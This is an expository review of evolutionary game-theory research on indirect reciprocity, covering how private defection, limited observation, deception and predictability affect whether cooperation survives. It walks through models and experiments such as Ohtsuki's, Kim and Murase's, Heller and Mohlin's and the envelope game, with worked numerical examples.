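The simplest norm is scoring, under which helping is always good and refusing is always bad. Honest cooperators cannot survive under it because they refuse recipients in bad standing. Refusing in public saves c but loses v, which is larger, so a player does better to help everyone in public. Once everyone does so, a bad reputation no longer reduces the help a player receives in public, and if players also help everyone in private, it doesn't reduce help there either. Defectors can then spread.

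To protect honesty, a norm must count helping a recipient in good standing as good and refusing one as bad. It must also specify how observers judge donors who meet a recipient in bad standing. Both helping and refusing are good under simple standing, only refusing is good under stern judging, both are bad under shunning, and only helping is good under scoring. Of these four rules, only scoring gives honest players an incentive to change strategy. A population can use any of the other three for public rounds and any of them for private rounds, so nine norms support honesty.

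Private defectors need one of the same three rules for judging public acts. They defect against everyone in private, which is compatible with any of the sixteen possible rules for judging private acts, so 3 × 16 = 48 norms can support them. Under nine of the sixteen, helping in private is never better for a donor's reputation than defecting, and b/c > Q/p is enough to support private defection. Under the other seven, helping in private improves a donor's reputation if others see it, so b/c must also stay within the upper limit, Q/(pq).

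Private defection is compatible with a wider variety of norms, 48 against nine. This does not make it five times as likely, because the model does not draw norms at random, and a population that cared about private conduct would be unlikely to choose a norm that ignored it.

Scoring can work in public rounds if players penalize bad standing in private ones. One stable rule is to help everybody in public but, in private, to refuse recipients in bad standing. It requires b/c to exceed Q/((1 − p)q), which is 2.3 in the first row of the table, because a player with a bad reputation loses only private help.

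### How many honest players it takes

The same model also shows which type earns more when both are common. Suppose that a share x of the population is honest, the rest are private defectors, and the norm is the one in the simulations, this time without errors. A recipient in good standing gets help from every honest donor, and from private defectors when the round is public. Its expected benefit per round is b(x + (1 − x)p). A private defection saves c, but with probability q it forfeits that benefit for 1/Q rounds. Honest cooperators therefore earn more whenever

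x + (1 − x)p > cQ/(bq).

In the first row of the table, honest cooperators outcompete private defectors once they exceed 13 per cent of the population. In the second row they never do. In the fourth row they always do, so even a few honest newcomers can displace private defectors.

Honesty becomes more profitable as it spreads, because honest donors reward a good reputation in private as well as in public. It can also greatly raise the whole population's average payoff. With b = 5, c = 1 and the first row's values, players average 4 points a round if all are honest and 0.7 if all are private defectors.

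Open defectors are harder to displace. When honest cooperators and open defectors mix under the same norm, the cooperators earn more only if their share of the population exceeds c/b, which is 20 per cent when b is five times c. A population that starts below that share needs another way to reach it. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest that competition between groups, or players moving towards more successful groups, would favour whichever stable rule produces the most cooperation.

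*Coevolution of social norms and cooperation in public and private situations* (2023) adds competition between groups to the model and lets the norms evolve too. Players copy successful members of their own group. Occasionally two groups come into conflict, and the one with the lower average payoff tends to adopt the other's norm. The norms can also raise or lower a donor's reputation when the donor makes the same choice in public and in private. The simulations ran for 10,000 generations, and others saw at most 10 per cent of private rounds.

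In the paper's two typical cases, cooperation collapsed at first because defectors did better inside every group, then recovered through conflicts between groups. When others almost never saw private rounds, cooperation recovered only in public. Above a certain chance of observation, it also recovered in private, and the surviving norms rewarded consistency, penalized inconsistency, or did both.

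A norm of this kind removes some of the private defector's protection. Observers remember past acts, so a private defection they happen to see can count against a donor even after it helps in public, which would otherwise restore its reputation. People seem to judge in a similar way. The paper cites an experiment in which they gave a lower reputation to someone who cooperated only in public than to someone who never cooperated. But in these simulations honesty also depends on conflict between groups, which a single large population would lack.

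### When everyone cheats a little

Real people may cheat now and then without following a fixed plan. In *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013) studied players who mostly follow a cooperative rule but sometimes defect regardless of the recipient's standing, hoping nobody finds out. They began with 4,096 strategies, each combining a way of acting with a way of judging others, and then tested how well the eight most efficient stable ones, known as the leading eight, resist cheating.

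An honest population keeps out players who cheat slightly if the benefit times the chance of discovery exceeds the cost, or bq > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, others must discover more than one in three cheats, whereas Ohtsuki and colleagues require only one in five when half of all rounds are public. Their 2015 model has a lower threshold because an unseen round leaves a donor's reputation unchanged, so a bad one can last for several rounds. In the cheating model, observers who miss a cheat assume that the donor did what it should have done, so a cheater who gets caught can recover in the next round and loses b only once.

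The required chance of discovery rises as cheating spreads because, as in the mixed population above, a good reputation brings in less help where donors often cheat, and so is less worth protecting. For four of the leading eight, the required chance is c/(b(1 − z)), where z is the share of rounds in which players already cheat. With b = 3 and c = 1, it is 0.33 when nobody cheats, 0.44 when players cheat in a quarter of rounds and 0.67 when they cheat in half. If they cheat in more than two-thirds, even certain discovery cannot reverse the spread of cheating. When the chance of discovery is below the required level, each generation cheats more than the last until everyone defects.

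Two other strategies in the leading eight resist cheaters better. Under these two, a player in bad standing can regain good standing only by helping someone in good standing. Under the previous four, it can also do so by refusing to help another player in bad standing. When players cheat in half of all rounds, the two stricter strategies need a discovery chance of 0.5, compared with 0.67 for the previous four.

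These cheats defect at random, so each defection carries the same risk of discovery. Private defectors are more dangerous in this respect because they wait for the rounds when the risk is lowest. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta cite a case closer to private defection among the Yámana of Patagonia, who shared food widely and punished those who did not. People reportedly still cheated when they caught prey that was easy to hide.

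### Players who pay to hide their defections

Tactical deceivers do not help others, even in public, but they hide this, for example by lying about what they have done. Hiding it lowers their payoff. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled how tactical deceivers fare against open defectors and conditional cooperators, who try to help only those who cooperate.

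Conditional cooperators are not perfect judges. They help even known defectors in a share s of rounds, because they make mistakes or because they do not always have a past round to go on. A deceiver pays d each round, and its concealment works with probability u. It therefore gets help from a conditional cooperator in a share u + s − us of rounds. In a population of conditional cooperators, who earn b − c from one another, a few deceivers can invade if

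b(u + s − us) − d > b − c.

When b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and d = 0.2, conditional cooperators earn 1 point a round. A deceiver earns 1.06 if concealment works 80 per cent of the time and 0.7 if it works half the time. Deceivers invade only if concealment works more than 75 per cent of the time.

Once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to deceive but still lose d from their payoffs. Open defectors do not lose d, so they replace the deceivers. Cooperation collapses even though open defectors could never have invaded the original cooperators directly.

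That result assumes that concealment works equally well however many deceivers there are. McNally and Jackson think it more likely that cooperators learn to spot deception as it becomes common, so they set u equal to the share of cooperators. Concealment then almost never works when deceivers are very common, but it almost always works when they are very rare, so rare deceivers can invade whenever deceiving costs less than cooperating.

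With the values above, the population settles at about 68 per cent cooperators and 32 per cent deceivers. Deceivers earn more than cooperators when the cooperators' share is above that level, and less when it is below. Open defectors cannot invade this mixture, but each player in it averages only 0.56 points a round, compared with the 1 point that cooperators would earn on their own.

The mix of cooperators and private defectors depends on d, the payoff lost to concealment. If d is 0.4, cooperators make up 91 per cent of the population. At 0.1 they make up half, and below 0.05 no stable mixture exists, so the population ends in open defection.

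The paper appears to reverse the inequality in its condition for a lone cooperator to do better than the deceivers around it. The cooperator loses c each time it helps a deceiver, which it does in a share s of rounds, so it loses an average of cs a round. Each deceiver loses d a round. The paper's payoffs therefore imply that the cooperator does better if d is greater than cs, not less as printed. In the paper's example, d is 0.2 and cs is 0.1, so the cooperator does better.

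### Deception in other primates

If cooperation creates openings for deception, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 non-human primate species (three prosimians, 17 monkeys and four apes). They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. Their deception data came from a catalogue of incidents that Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten had collected from primate researchers, plus cases published later.

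More cooperative species had more reported deception, after adjustments for relatedness between species, relative neocortex size, and the number of papers published on each species. The association held for free-ranging animals alone (p = 0.010) and with captive animals included (p = 0.005). Neocortex size had no significant effect of its own in either analysis.

The evidence is weak, as McNally and Jackson acknowledge. Nearly all the deception reports are anecdotes, which depend on what observers noticed and how they interpreted it. The cooperation score records only whether a behaviour occurs in a species, so a rare habit counts as much as a daily one. The definition of deception covers any misleading act that benefits the animal, even one unrelated to hiding a failure to cooperate. Species with more complicated social lives might simply have more occasions to help and to mislead one another.

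### What the players have to know

In all of these models, donors agree about who deserves help, either because the population shares one set of reputations or because everyone sees the same acts and judges them alike. This agreement helps honest cooperators, and they might not have it elsewhere. If donors disagreed, an honest player who refused to help a defector could look like a defector to someone who thought well of the recipient. However, *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds that some cooperative norms remain stable under private judgement if interactions go on long enough.

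Players also keep the same rule for life, and selection acts on their average payoffs only after many rounds. A private defector therefore cannot become more careful after nearly being caught, and nobody learns from being exploited. Learning could help victims protect themselves, but it could also help defectors choose safer moments to defect.

The models also favour private defectors by assuming that they always know which rounds are private. In the second row of the table, 80 per cent of rounds are public, others see one private round in ten, and honesty cannot survive. With b = 5 and c = 1, a private defector among honest players saves 20 points in 100 rounds as a donor. Others see two of its defections, and it loses 6.1 points of help for each, so it comes out 7.8 points ahead. If it mistakes one public round in 20 for a private one, it saves 24 points, but others see six defections and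 it loses 36.6 points. It does better than an honest player only if it makes this mistake in fewer than about one public round in 50.

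## How much must others see, and what must they see?

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that if donors know a recipient's reputation only with probability q, cooperation needs a benefit-to-cost ratio b/c above 1/q. When donors know one reputation in ten, help must be worth more than ten times what it costs. Yet Kim and Murase (2025) show in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* that cooperation is exactly as stable when observers miss nine acts in ten at random as when they see every act. The two results are compatible because the first concerns whether donors know a recipient's reputation and the second concerns whether observers see people's acts.

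### Missed acts and missing reputations

In Nowak and Sigmund's setting, as Ohtsuki and colleagues describe it, observers judge every act, but the next donor knows the recipient's reputation only with probability q. Suppose that a donor who doesn't know it assumes it is good. In an honest population with b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.1, a player who defects always gets a bad reputation, but loses the next benefit only if the next donor knows about it, so the expected loss is qb = 0.3. The player's next act then replaces the bad reputation. Defecting saves 1 point, which is more than the expected loss, so the player gains by defecting. Deterrence requires qb > c.

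In Kim and Murase's setting, donors always know the recipient's reputation, but observers see each act only with probability q, and an act they miss leaves the old reputation in place. If q is 0.1 and receiving help is worth 3 points, a player who defects has a 10 per cent chance of getting a bad reputation. A player who gets one loses about 30 points, because it takes ten rounds on average before anyone sees them help. The expected loss from defecting is therefore 3 points, the same as if observers saw every act. The value of q makes no difference, and cooperation requires only b > c.

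Kim and Murase build on *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025), which characterised the stable norms for populations whose members share their opinions but make errors. The cancellation also holds for norms that depend on the donor's own previous standing.

Nowak and Sigmund's condition doesn't account for the long wait to recover a lost reputation. Kim and Murase derive theirs by assuming that reputations aren't forgotten. When they add forgetting, by letting donors and observers treat a recipient as unknown with probability 1 − q, cooperation again requires qb > c. The same requirement applies if observers mistake a defection for cooperation with probability 1 − q, as in the cheating model of Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta. A community that sees little can therefore protect cooperation by keeping its last judgment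 of a player until it has new evidence.

The cancellation also requires players to stay long enough for a bad reputation to hurt them. Suppose each round counts for δ = 0.9 of the one before. A player who always defects then receives b each round until someone sees a defection, and nothing afterwards. It would get the same from a partner playing grim, so the threshold is also the same, and q must be above 0.056 when b = 3 and c = 1. Kim and Murase likewise warn that observation should not be too rare where players soon leave.

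Punishment can relax the 1/q condition. In Kim and Murase's version, a donor can give up α to take β from a recipient in bad standing, while still helping recipients whose standing is unknown. Cooperation can then be stable if q(b + β) exceeds both c and α. With b = 3, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 4, donors need to know more than one reputation in seven, instead of more than one in three. Punishment reduces the population's payoff only slightly here because hardly anyone ends up in bad standing. Where errors often give innocent players a bad reputation, punishment can leave everyone worse off than if they all defected.

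### Gaps the actor can recognise

Kim and Murase's donors cannot tell which of their acts observers will miss, whereas private defectors can, at least in part. Ohtsuki and colleagues' honesty condition covers both cases. It is b/c > Q/q, where Q is the share of all rounds that others observe. Without public rounds, every round has the same chance q of being observed, so Q = q and the condition becomes b/c > 1.

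To see how much recognition matters, suppose others always observe half of all rounds, but the division into public and private rounds varies.

| Share of public rounds (p) | Chance others observe a private round (q) | Honesty needs b/c above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | no ratio is enough |

A good reputation is worth 2b in every row, because it lasts two rounds on average. The rows differ in the chance that a private defection will damage it. In the first row a defector always faces a one-in-two risk, while in the fourth it can defect only in rounds where the risk is one in eleven. Observers with limited time would therefore do better to spread their attention unpredictably than to watch the same occasions every time.

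### A few past acts instead of a reputation

In the models so far, everyone agrees on whether a player's reputation is good or bad. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) instead study strangers who meet at random in a very large population. Each player's only information about a partner is a private sample of k of the partner's past acts towards others, drawn at random from the partner's whole history. Most players choose whatever earns them the highest long-run average payoff. A few follow a fixed rule regardless of what it earns, such as tossing a coin in every round to decide whether to cooperate.

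Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l. A player therefore gains g by defecting if the partner cooperates, and l if the partner defects.

The committed players make a large difference even when they are very rare. Without them, some strategies can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, such as those that leave every player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. When committed players are present, a partner with more defections on record is more likely to defect again, so players are no longer indifferent.

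If g is greater than l, cooperation fails however many acts players sample. Defecting gains a player most against partners who are likely to cooperate, so a player who defects only some of the time does best to defect against those with the cleanest records. A player who always defects therefore receives at least as much cooperation as anyone else, and also gains from every defection. Heller and Mohlin prove that universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives a small number of committed players, provided that the committed players do not all behave exactly like the rest and that each player responds only to the sample of the partner's acts. If players may also use their own history and the date, Heller and Mohlin rule out only full cooperation.

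If g is less than l, players gain more by defecting against likely defectors than against likely cooperators, so they have a reason to defect against partners with bad records. Cooperation can then survive if players see at least two of a partner's past acts. They cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some defect and others cooperate.

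The response to a single defection must be mixed. If everyone overlooked one defection, a player could safely defect now and then, because with two acts sampled, someone who defects in 1 per cent of rounds shows two defections in only one sample in 10,000. But if everyone responded to a single defection by defecting, each defection would appear in two later samples on average and provoke two more, which would provoke four, until cooperation collapsed.

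Heller and Mohlin give an example with g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, in which the committed players toss coins. In equilibrium, one normal player in six defects after seeing a single defection. Each defection appears in two samples on average, and a player whose partner responds by defecting gets −3 instead of 1. The expected loss from each defection is therefore 2 × 1/6 × 4, or 1.33 points.

Against a partner whose sample shows no defections, defecting gains only 1 point, so players cooperate. A partner with one defection has a one-in-three chance of being a coin-tosser, and so a one-in-six chance of defecting now. Defecting gains 1 point if the partner cooperates and 3 if the partner defects, so the average gain is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 1.33, which leaves players indifferent. A partner with two defections is almost certainly a coin-tosser, and defecting gains 2 points on average. If the share of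 players who defect in response to one defection drifts below one in six, those players earn more than the others and their share recovers. If it drifts moderately above, they earn less.

A player who defects at random in one round in ten would average about 0.95 points a round in this population, compared with 1 for the others. But the model assumes that all past acts are equally likely to appear in a sample, and a private defector would choose acts that seldom appear. If the rest of the population behaved as before, defecting against a partner with a clean sample would benefit the player whenever the defection was less than three-quarters as likely as an average act to appear.

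Sampling only one act gives weaker protection against defectors. Some players must still cooperate after seeing a single defection, so they cooperate even with someone who always defects. Cooperation then requires g to be below 1 as well as below l. When players sample two acts, they always see two defections from someone who always defects, so normal players never cooperate with that person.

### Seeing what the other player did

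A defection looks different if the other player defected too, so Heller and Mohlin compare seeing only the partner's own acts with three other kinds of information.

A record of conflicts shows whether both players cooperated in a past round but not who was at fault, as when two traders complain about each other and no outsider can check either story. To deter defection, each conflict on a player's record must provoke more than g/(l + 1) defections by later partners. If g is greater than (l + 1)/2, this is more than half a defection. Because a conflict goes on both the victim's and the defector's records, each defection would then provoke more than one further defection in total, and defection would spread through the population. Cooperation can survive when g is below (l + 1)/2.

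The threshold stays the same if players instead see what both sides did. When g is above (l + 1)/2, normal players have to respond to bad records so often that someone who defected against a cooperator is more likely to be normal than committed. Mutual defection is a worse sign, because it probably involved a committed player, so observers respond to it by defecting. But this penalises players for defecting against likely defectors, which removes their reason to treat good and bad partners differently.

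Cooperation can survive in every prisoner's dilemma if players see only how their partner treated people who cooperated. Because a partner's actions toward defectors stay hidden, a player can defect against a likely defector without damaging their own record, provided the other player does defect. Observers who know less about each past round can therefore support cooperation in more games than observers who know everything that happened in it.

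The table classifies four games by these rules, for players who sample at least two rounds.

| g | l | (l + 1)/2 | Partner's own acts | Conflicts | Both players' acts | Acts towards cooperators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1.5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | no | yes | yes | yes |

In the last row, a record of conflicts works where a record of the partner's own acts fails. If a partner defects, the round counts as a conflict whatever the player does, so the player's own defection adds nothing to its record. Defecting against likely defectors therefore harms a player's record less than defecting against likely cooperators.

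The donation game lies on the border between success and failure. Mutual cooperation gives each player b − c, so we divide all payoffs by that amount to fit Heller and Mohlin's scale. Defecting saves c whether or not the partner cooperates, so g and l both equal c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, both are 0.5.

When g = l and players see only the partner's own acts, cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but only defection is evolutionarily stable. The gain from defecting is the same whatever the partner is likely to do, so players have no strict incentive to defect against partners with bad records. If players give up even slightly less by cooperating when the partner cooperates too, as they might when two people share a heavy job, g falls below l and cooperation can be stable, but if they give up slightly more, cooperation fails.

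Conflict records or full accounts of past rounds can also make cooperation stable in the donation game, if b is more than twice c. But the earlier results for honest cooperators relied on shared labels of good and bad standing. Heller and Mohlin's results imply that a population with a few committed players cannot build such labels from samples of the partner's own acts. If it could, cooperation would survive even when g is greater than l.

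### When observers lack the context

Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, study observers who see a donor's act but may not know the recipient's reputation. An observer who doesn't know it can't tell whether a refusal to help was selfish or deserved.

One search covered every combination of eight ways to act and 64 norms for judging donors, where a recipient can be good, bad or unknown. Apart from mirror images that swap the labels "good" and "bad", the only way of acting that produced stable cooperation was to help good and unknown recipients and refuse bad ones. If the donor and the observer either both know the recipient's reputation or both don't, cooperation requires qb > c, where q is the probability that they know it, b is what the recipient gains from help and c is what the donor gives up. At b = 3 and c = 1, they must know more than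 one reputation in three.

A donor may know that the recipient is bad when the observer does not. Under what Nakamura and Masuda call suspicious norms, the observer condemns any refusal to help an unknown recipient, so the donor gets a bad reputation for a justified refusal. Unconditional cooperators never run that risk. If b is large enough compared with c, they can replace the discriminating players, which leaves nobody to refuse defectors.

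Under trustful norms, observers excuse any refusal to help a recipient whose standing they do not know. This protects honest donors but also excuses defectors. When nearly everyone is in good standing, a defection reduces future help only if the observer knew the recipient's standing and the next donor knows the defector's. If each has probability q, cooperation requires q²b > c. At b = 3 and c = 1, the observer and the next donor must each know more than about 58 per cent of reputations. Private defectors might exploit this by choosing victims whose standing few people know.

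### When observers disagree

The models of Kim and Murase and of Ohtsuki and colleagues assume that everyone agrees about each player's standing. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this assumption to having a central authority that observes everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. Without such an authority, a single mistake can spread. For example, if Ben helps Ann but Cara wrongly marks him as bad, Cara later refuses to help him. Ann still thinks well of Ben, so she marks Cara as bad and refuses to help her, and people who trust Cara may then turn against Ann.

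Christian Hilbe and colleagues (2018) simulated populations whose members judged one another privately and made mistakes. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) reports that the leading eight norms could not maintain cooperation in those simulations. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki developed a mathematical method for tracking who thinks well of whom, and used it to test 16 norms against one another. Under every norm, players help those they consider good and refuse those they consider bad, but the norms differ in how players judge others.

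Stern judging, under which donors must refuse to help bad recipients, fails completely. Errors accumulate until every player, including those who never help, looks good to half the population and bad to the other half, so good behaviour earns no better reputation than bad behaviour.

Simple standing can survive because observers who use it approve of anything a donor does to a recipient they consider bad. If the donor helps, they all approve, even if they disagree about whether the recipient is good. With a 10 per cent error rate, simple standing is stable when b is three times c, but not when b is 1.1 times or 20 times c. At 20 times, players who think well of everyone invade. They never refuse to help, so they avoid the bad reputation that others get for refusing someone whom some observers consider good.

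The choice between norms matters much more when opinions are private than in the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, since stern judging fails and shunning is stable only in a narrow range of conditions. Observers in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis still have a great advantage over those who face people who defect in private, because everyone in the population sees every act.

Kim and Murase's cancellation no longer holds if observers also miss acts. Two people who see different acts form different opinions of the same player, and the fewer acts each sees, the less they agree. Kim and Murase cite a proof that if opinions become completely independent, no norm can keep cooperation stable in a population where everyone follows it. Gossip is therefore valuable even when it adds no new observations, because people who compare opinions agree more often about whom to help.

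### Seeing the partner's choice before making your own

A player may also see its partner's choice in the current round, which lets it exploit the partner's cooperation before the partner can change course. In *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020) call games "transparent" if players have some chance of seeing each other's current choice. They show that in a single-round transparent prisoner's dilemma, players in equilibrium defect whatever that chance is.

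For repeated games, the researchers ran 80 evolutionary simulations over a billion generations, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, either one player saw the other's choice before making its own, or neither did. Both players reacted equally fast on average, so each had at most a 50 per cent chance of seeing the other's choice. Strategies could respond to the other player's choice, when it was visible, and to what both players had done in the previous round. The researchers counted a population as cooperative if its average payoff exceeded 2.7, which is 90 per cent of the reward for mutual cooperation.

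Cooperation developed quickly when players had a low chance of seeing each other's choices and more slowly when the chance was moderate. It became much rarer once the chance rose above about 35 per cent. By contrast, in a game where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, frequent cooperation emerged only when the chance was high, because a player who sees the other heading for one concert can follow. The simulations have no bystanders or reputations, so players get no credit from anyone else for cooperating visibly.

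## Does it pay to be predictable?

A player who knows that its partner is about to cooperate can take the benefit and give nothing back. In Unakafov and colleagues' simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, when players could often see each other's current choice, every strategy became predictable enough for a best reply to replace it. Those replies could themselves be weak and short-lived. Yet Axelrod concluded from his tournaments that successful strategies are easy for others to read. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) lists this clarity with three other properties he identified: never defecting first, retaliating and forgiving.

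Being predictable can help or hurt a player, depending on what others can predict. They may know its action, for example that it will cooperate this round whatever they do. They may know its rule, such as "I cooperate as long as you do", so they know how its action depends on theirs. Or they may detect its intention to defect from its face or manner. A private defector wants others to mistake its rule for an honest cooperator's and to miss its intention when it defects.

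### Known actions and known rules

Suppose a partner cooperates with probability x if the player cooperated in the previous round, and with probability y if the player defected. By cooperating now, the player gives up c and raises the chance of getting b in the next round by x − y. Cooperating therefore pays when

δb(x − y) > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the difference between x and y must be more than 0.37 to deter defection. For an unconditional cooperator x and y are both 1, and for someone who tosses a coin every round they are both 0.5. The player does best to defect against either of them, even though the first is perfectly predictable and the second is not predictable at all, because neither responds to what the player does. Tit for tat has a difference of 1. If it makes the wrong move 20 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.6, which still deters defection. If it does so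 35 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.3, which is too small.

A rule also has to be known before it can deter anyone. Suppose the player is unsure whether its partner plays grim or cooperates unconditionally. Always defecting would earn it 3 points in total against grim and 30 against an unconditional cooperator, while cooperating would earn it 20 against either. It should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of grim is above 37 per cent, which is c/(δb) again. A retaliator that others mistake for an unconditional cooperator will have to retaliate, and then it loses the partnership too. Making its rule clear helps it avoid this, but does not guarantee success. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

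### Evolution among predictable and unpredictable neighbours

Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, tested which strategies evolve when players can rely on meeting familiar strategies and when they cannot. They put 1,024 players on a 32-by-32 grid with joined edges. In each update, every player met each of its eight neighbours for one round, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One gene set a player's probability of cooperating with a new neighbour, and four more set the probability after each possible outcome of their last round. All five probabilities started at 0.5.

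After each update, a fixed share of players died at random and the offspring of other players took their places, with higher scorers more likely to reproduce. The parent was a neighbour of the dead player in structured populations and could be any player in well-mixed ones. Each of a newborn's genes had a small chance of mutating to a random value between 0 and 1. After each run of 500,000 updates, the researchers traced the ancestors of one surviving player back to the start. They averaged the results of 80 runs.

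When 1 per cent of players died per update, cooperation evolved at low mutation rates, and defection evolved when the rate exceeded about 2.5 per cent per gene in structured populations or 1.5 per cent in well-mixed ones. With five genes, these thresholds correspond to roughly 12 per cent of newborns differing from their parents in structured populations and 7 per cent in well-mixed ones.

In structured populations with 1 per cent mutation, the average player evolved to cooperate 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and 23 per cent of the time after a partner had exploited it. With 5 per cent mutation, the figures were 46 and 32 per cent. The difference between these two rates (x and y for a player that had just cooperated) fell from 0.76 to 0.14, so neighbours had little to gain by cooperating with it. Iliopoulos and colleagues interpret the 46 per cent as bait, with defectors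 cooperating now and then to exploit someone later. I doubt this, because the gene for cooperating after mutual cooperation varied about as much as a gene that has no effect (a variance of 0.091, against 0.083 for chance).

Two further results fit the idea that cooperation depends on whether players can anticipate their partners. Players that could remember two rounds kept cooperating at higher mutation rates per genome than players that remembered one. When the researchers changed the mutation rate mid-run, populations switched quickly between defection and cooperation.

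A higher death rate also produced defection, but this is weaker evidence about predictability, because shorter relationships make defection more attractive even when every partner's rule is known. Two neighbours play each other for about 50 rounds on average if 1 per cent of players die per update, and for about five if 10 per cent die. The mutation results are stronger evidence, though mutation also breaks up clusters of related cooperators, which protect each other on a grid.

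### How people treat a partner they can predict perfectly

Evolution can find a good reply to a predictable rule by trial and error, but people have to work it out. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) made this as easy as they could in *Facing the Grim Truth*. Their subjects knew they were playing against a robot that used grim, so they didn't have to guess their partner's rule or worry about its welfare. They had to pass a quiz on how it worked, and before each choice the screen showed what the robot was about to do.

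Mutual cooperation earned the subject 75 points, and mutual defection 30. Defecting against a cooperating robot earned 120, and cooperating against a defecting one earned 15. If δ is the known chance of another round, always cooperating is worth 75/(1 − δ) points on average, and always defecting is worth 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth more when δ is above 0.5. Because δ never changes during a game, the best policy is to cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it is below.

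Each subject played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. Two of 100 students and one of 149 online workers followed the best policy throughout. In a later laboratory session with longer games, three of 101 students did so. Allowing for mistakes in about 5 per cent of choices raises the shares only to 5, 3 and 8 per cent.

Subjects did cooperate more when the game was likely to last longer. Among the first group of students, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7. But over half of subjects in the first two groups cooperated at δ = 0.4, where defecting was slightly better (140 points against 125). In the longer games, 22 per cent of first-round choices at δ = 0.85 were defections, although defecting was worth 290 points on average and cooperating was worth 500.

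Many subjects also made mistakes after the first round. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after they had defected, which could only lose them points because the robot always defected once a subject had done so. (For the later session, the paper's introduction gives 40 per cent, but its results show that this is the share who never made the mistake.) About three-quarters of subjects played at least one game in which they began by cooperating and then switched to defection for good. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing, and think many of these subjects were trying to guess which round would be the last. End-timing became more common as subjects gained experience.

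End-timing has the same motive as private defection, since the player defects when it thinks the partner will have no chance to respond. It also shows a weakness of grim as a deterrent. When a partner defects because it wrongly guesses that the game is about to end, the grim player also loses the rest of the partnership, which is worth 18 points in the donation game at δ = 0.9. An honest cooperator whose partners make this mistake may do better with a rule that is just as clear but more forgiving.

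### Cooperating without looking

The robot's subjects faced the same temptation in every game. In life, temptation varies, and a partner who is reliable when little is at stake may not be reliable when the stakes are high. In *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, Burton-Chellew and West (2012) studied the game show *Golden Balls*, whose contestants play a single prisoner's dilemma, often for very large sums. Contestants cooperated less when the stakes were larger.

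In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) asked why people trust those who do good without first considering what they would sacrifice. In their envelope game, the first player can open an envelope to learn how large her temptation to defect is before she chooses whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and what she chose, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

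Suppose cooperation earns each player 1 point a round. If the first player defects, she gets the amount in the envelope and the second player loses 20 points. The envelope holds 2 points nine times in ten and 20 points one time in ten. At δ = 0.9, a lasting relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points to her.

If she looks, she will cooperate when the temptation is 2 and defect when it is 20, because the relationship is worth only 10 points to her. The second player then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points a round and does better to leave. If she doesn't look, she can only compare the value of the relationship with the average temptation, which is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points. That is less than 10, so she cooperates, and the second player does better to stay.

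Cooperation without looking is then an equilibrium if the second player leaves after any look or defection. This threat is credible if he takes one look as a sign that she will keep looking. In general, the average temptation must be less than g/(1 − δ), where g is what she earns in a cooperative round. Looking matters only if the largest temptation exceeds that value. In the example, both conditions hold when δ is between about 0.74 and 0.95. Above that range, she would cooperate even after seeing the 20, and below it, she would defect without opening the envelope.

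Ignorance helps her only because the second player can see that she hasn't looked. If she could look in secret, she would cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, take the 20 points when they were available, and average 15.3 points instead of 10. The second player would have to notice about one look in eight to remove her gain from looking in secret.

Hoffman and colleagues found that evolution can also lead players to cooperate without looking, so nobody has to reason this through. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) proposes a related model in which players meet only once. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing the 'envelope game'* (2015) illustrates the idea by contrasting Mother Teresa, whom many people regard as nearly a saint, with the actor Sean Penn, whom many mocked for bringing a publicist and a photographer when he went to help after Hurricane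 Katrina. Bringing a photographer suggests that the helper has thought about who will see.

A private defector also has to look before each choice, to check whether anyone is watching. If partners see it checking, they learn that its cooperation depends on whether it is being watched, even if they never catch it defecting. But checking for observers is easier to hide than opening an envelope.

### Intentions that show

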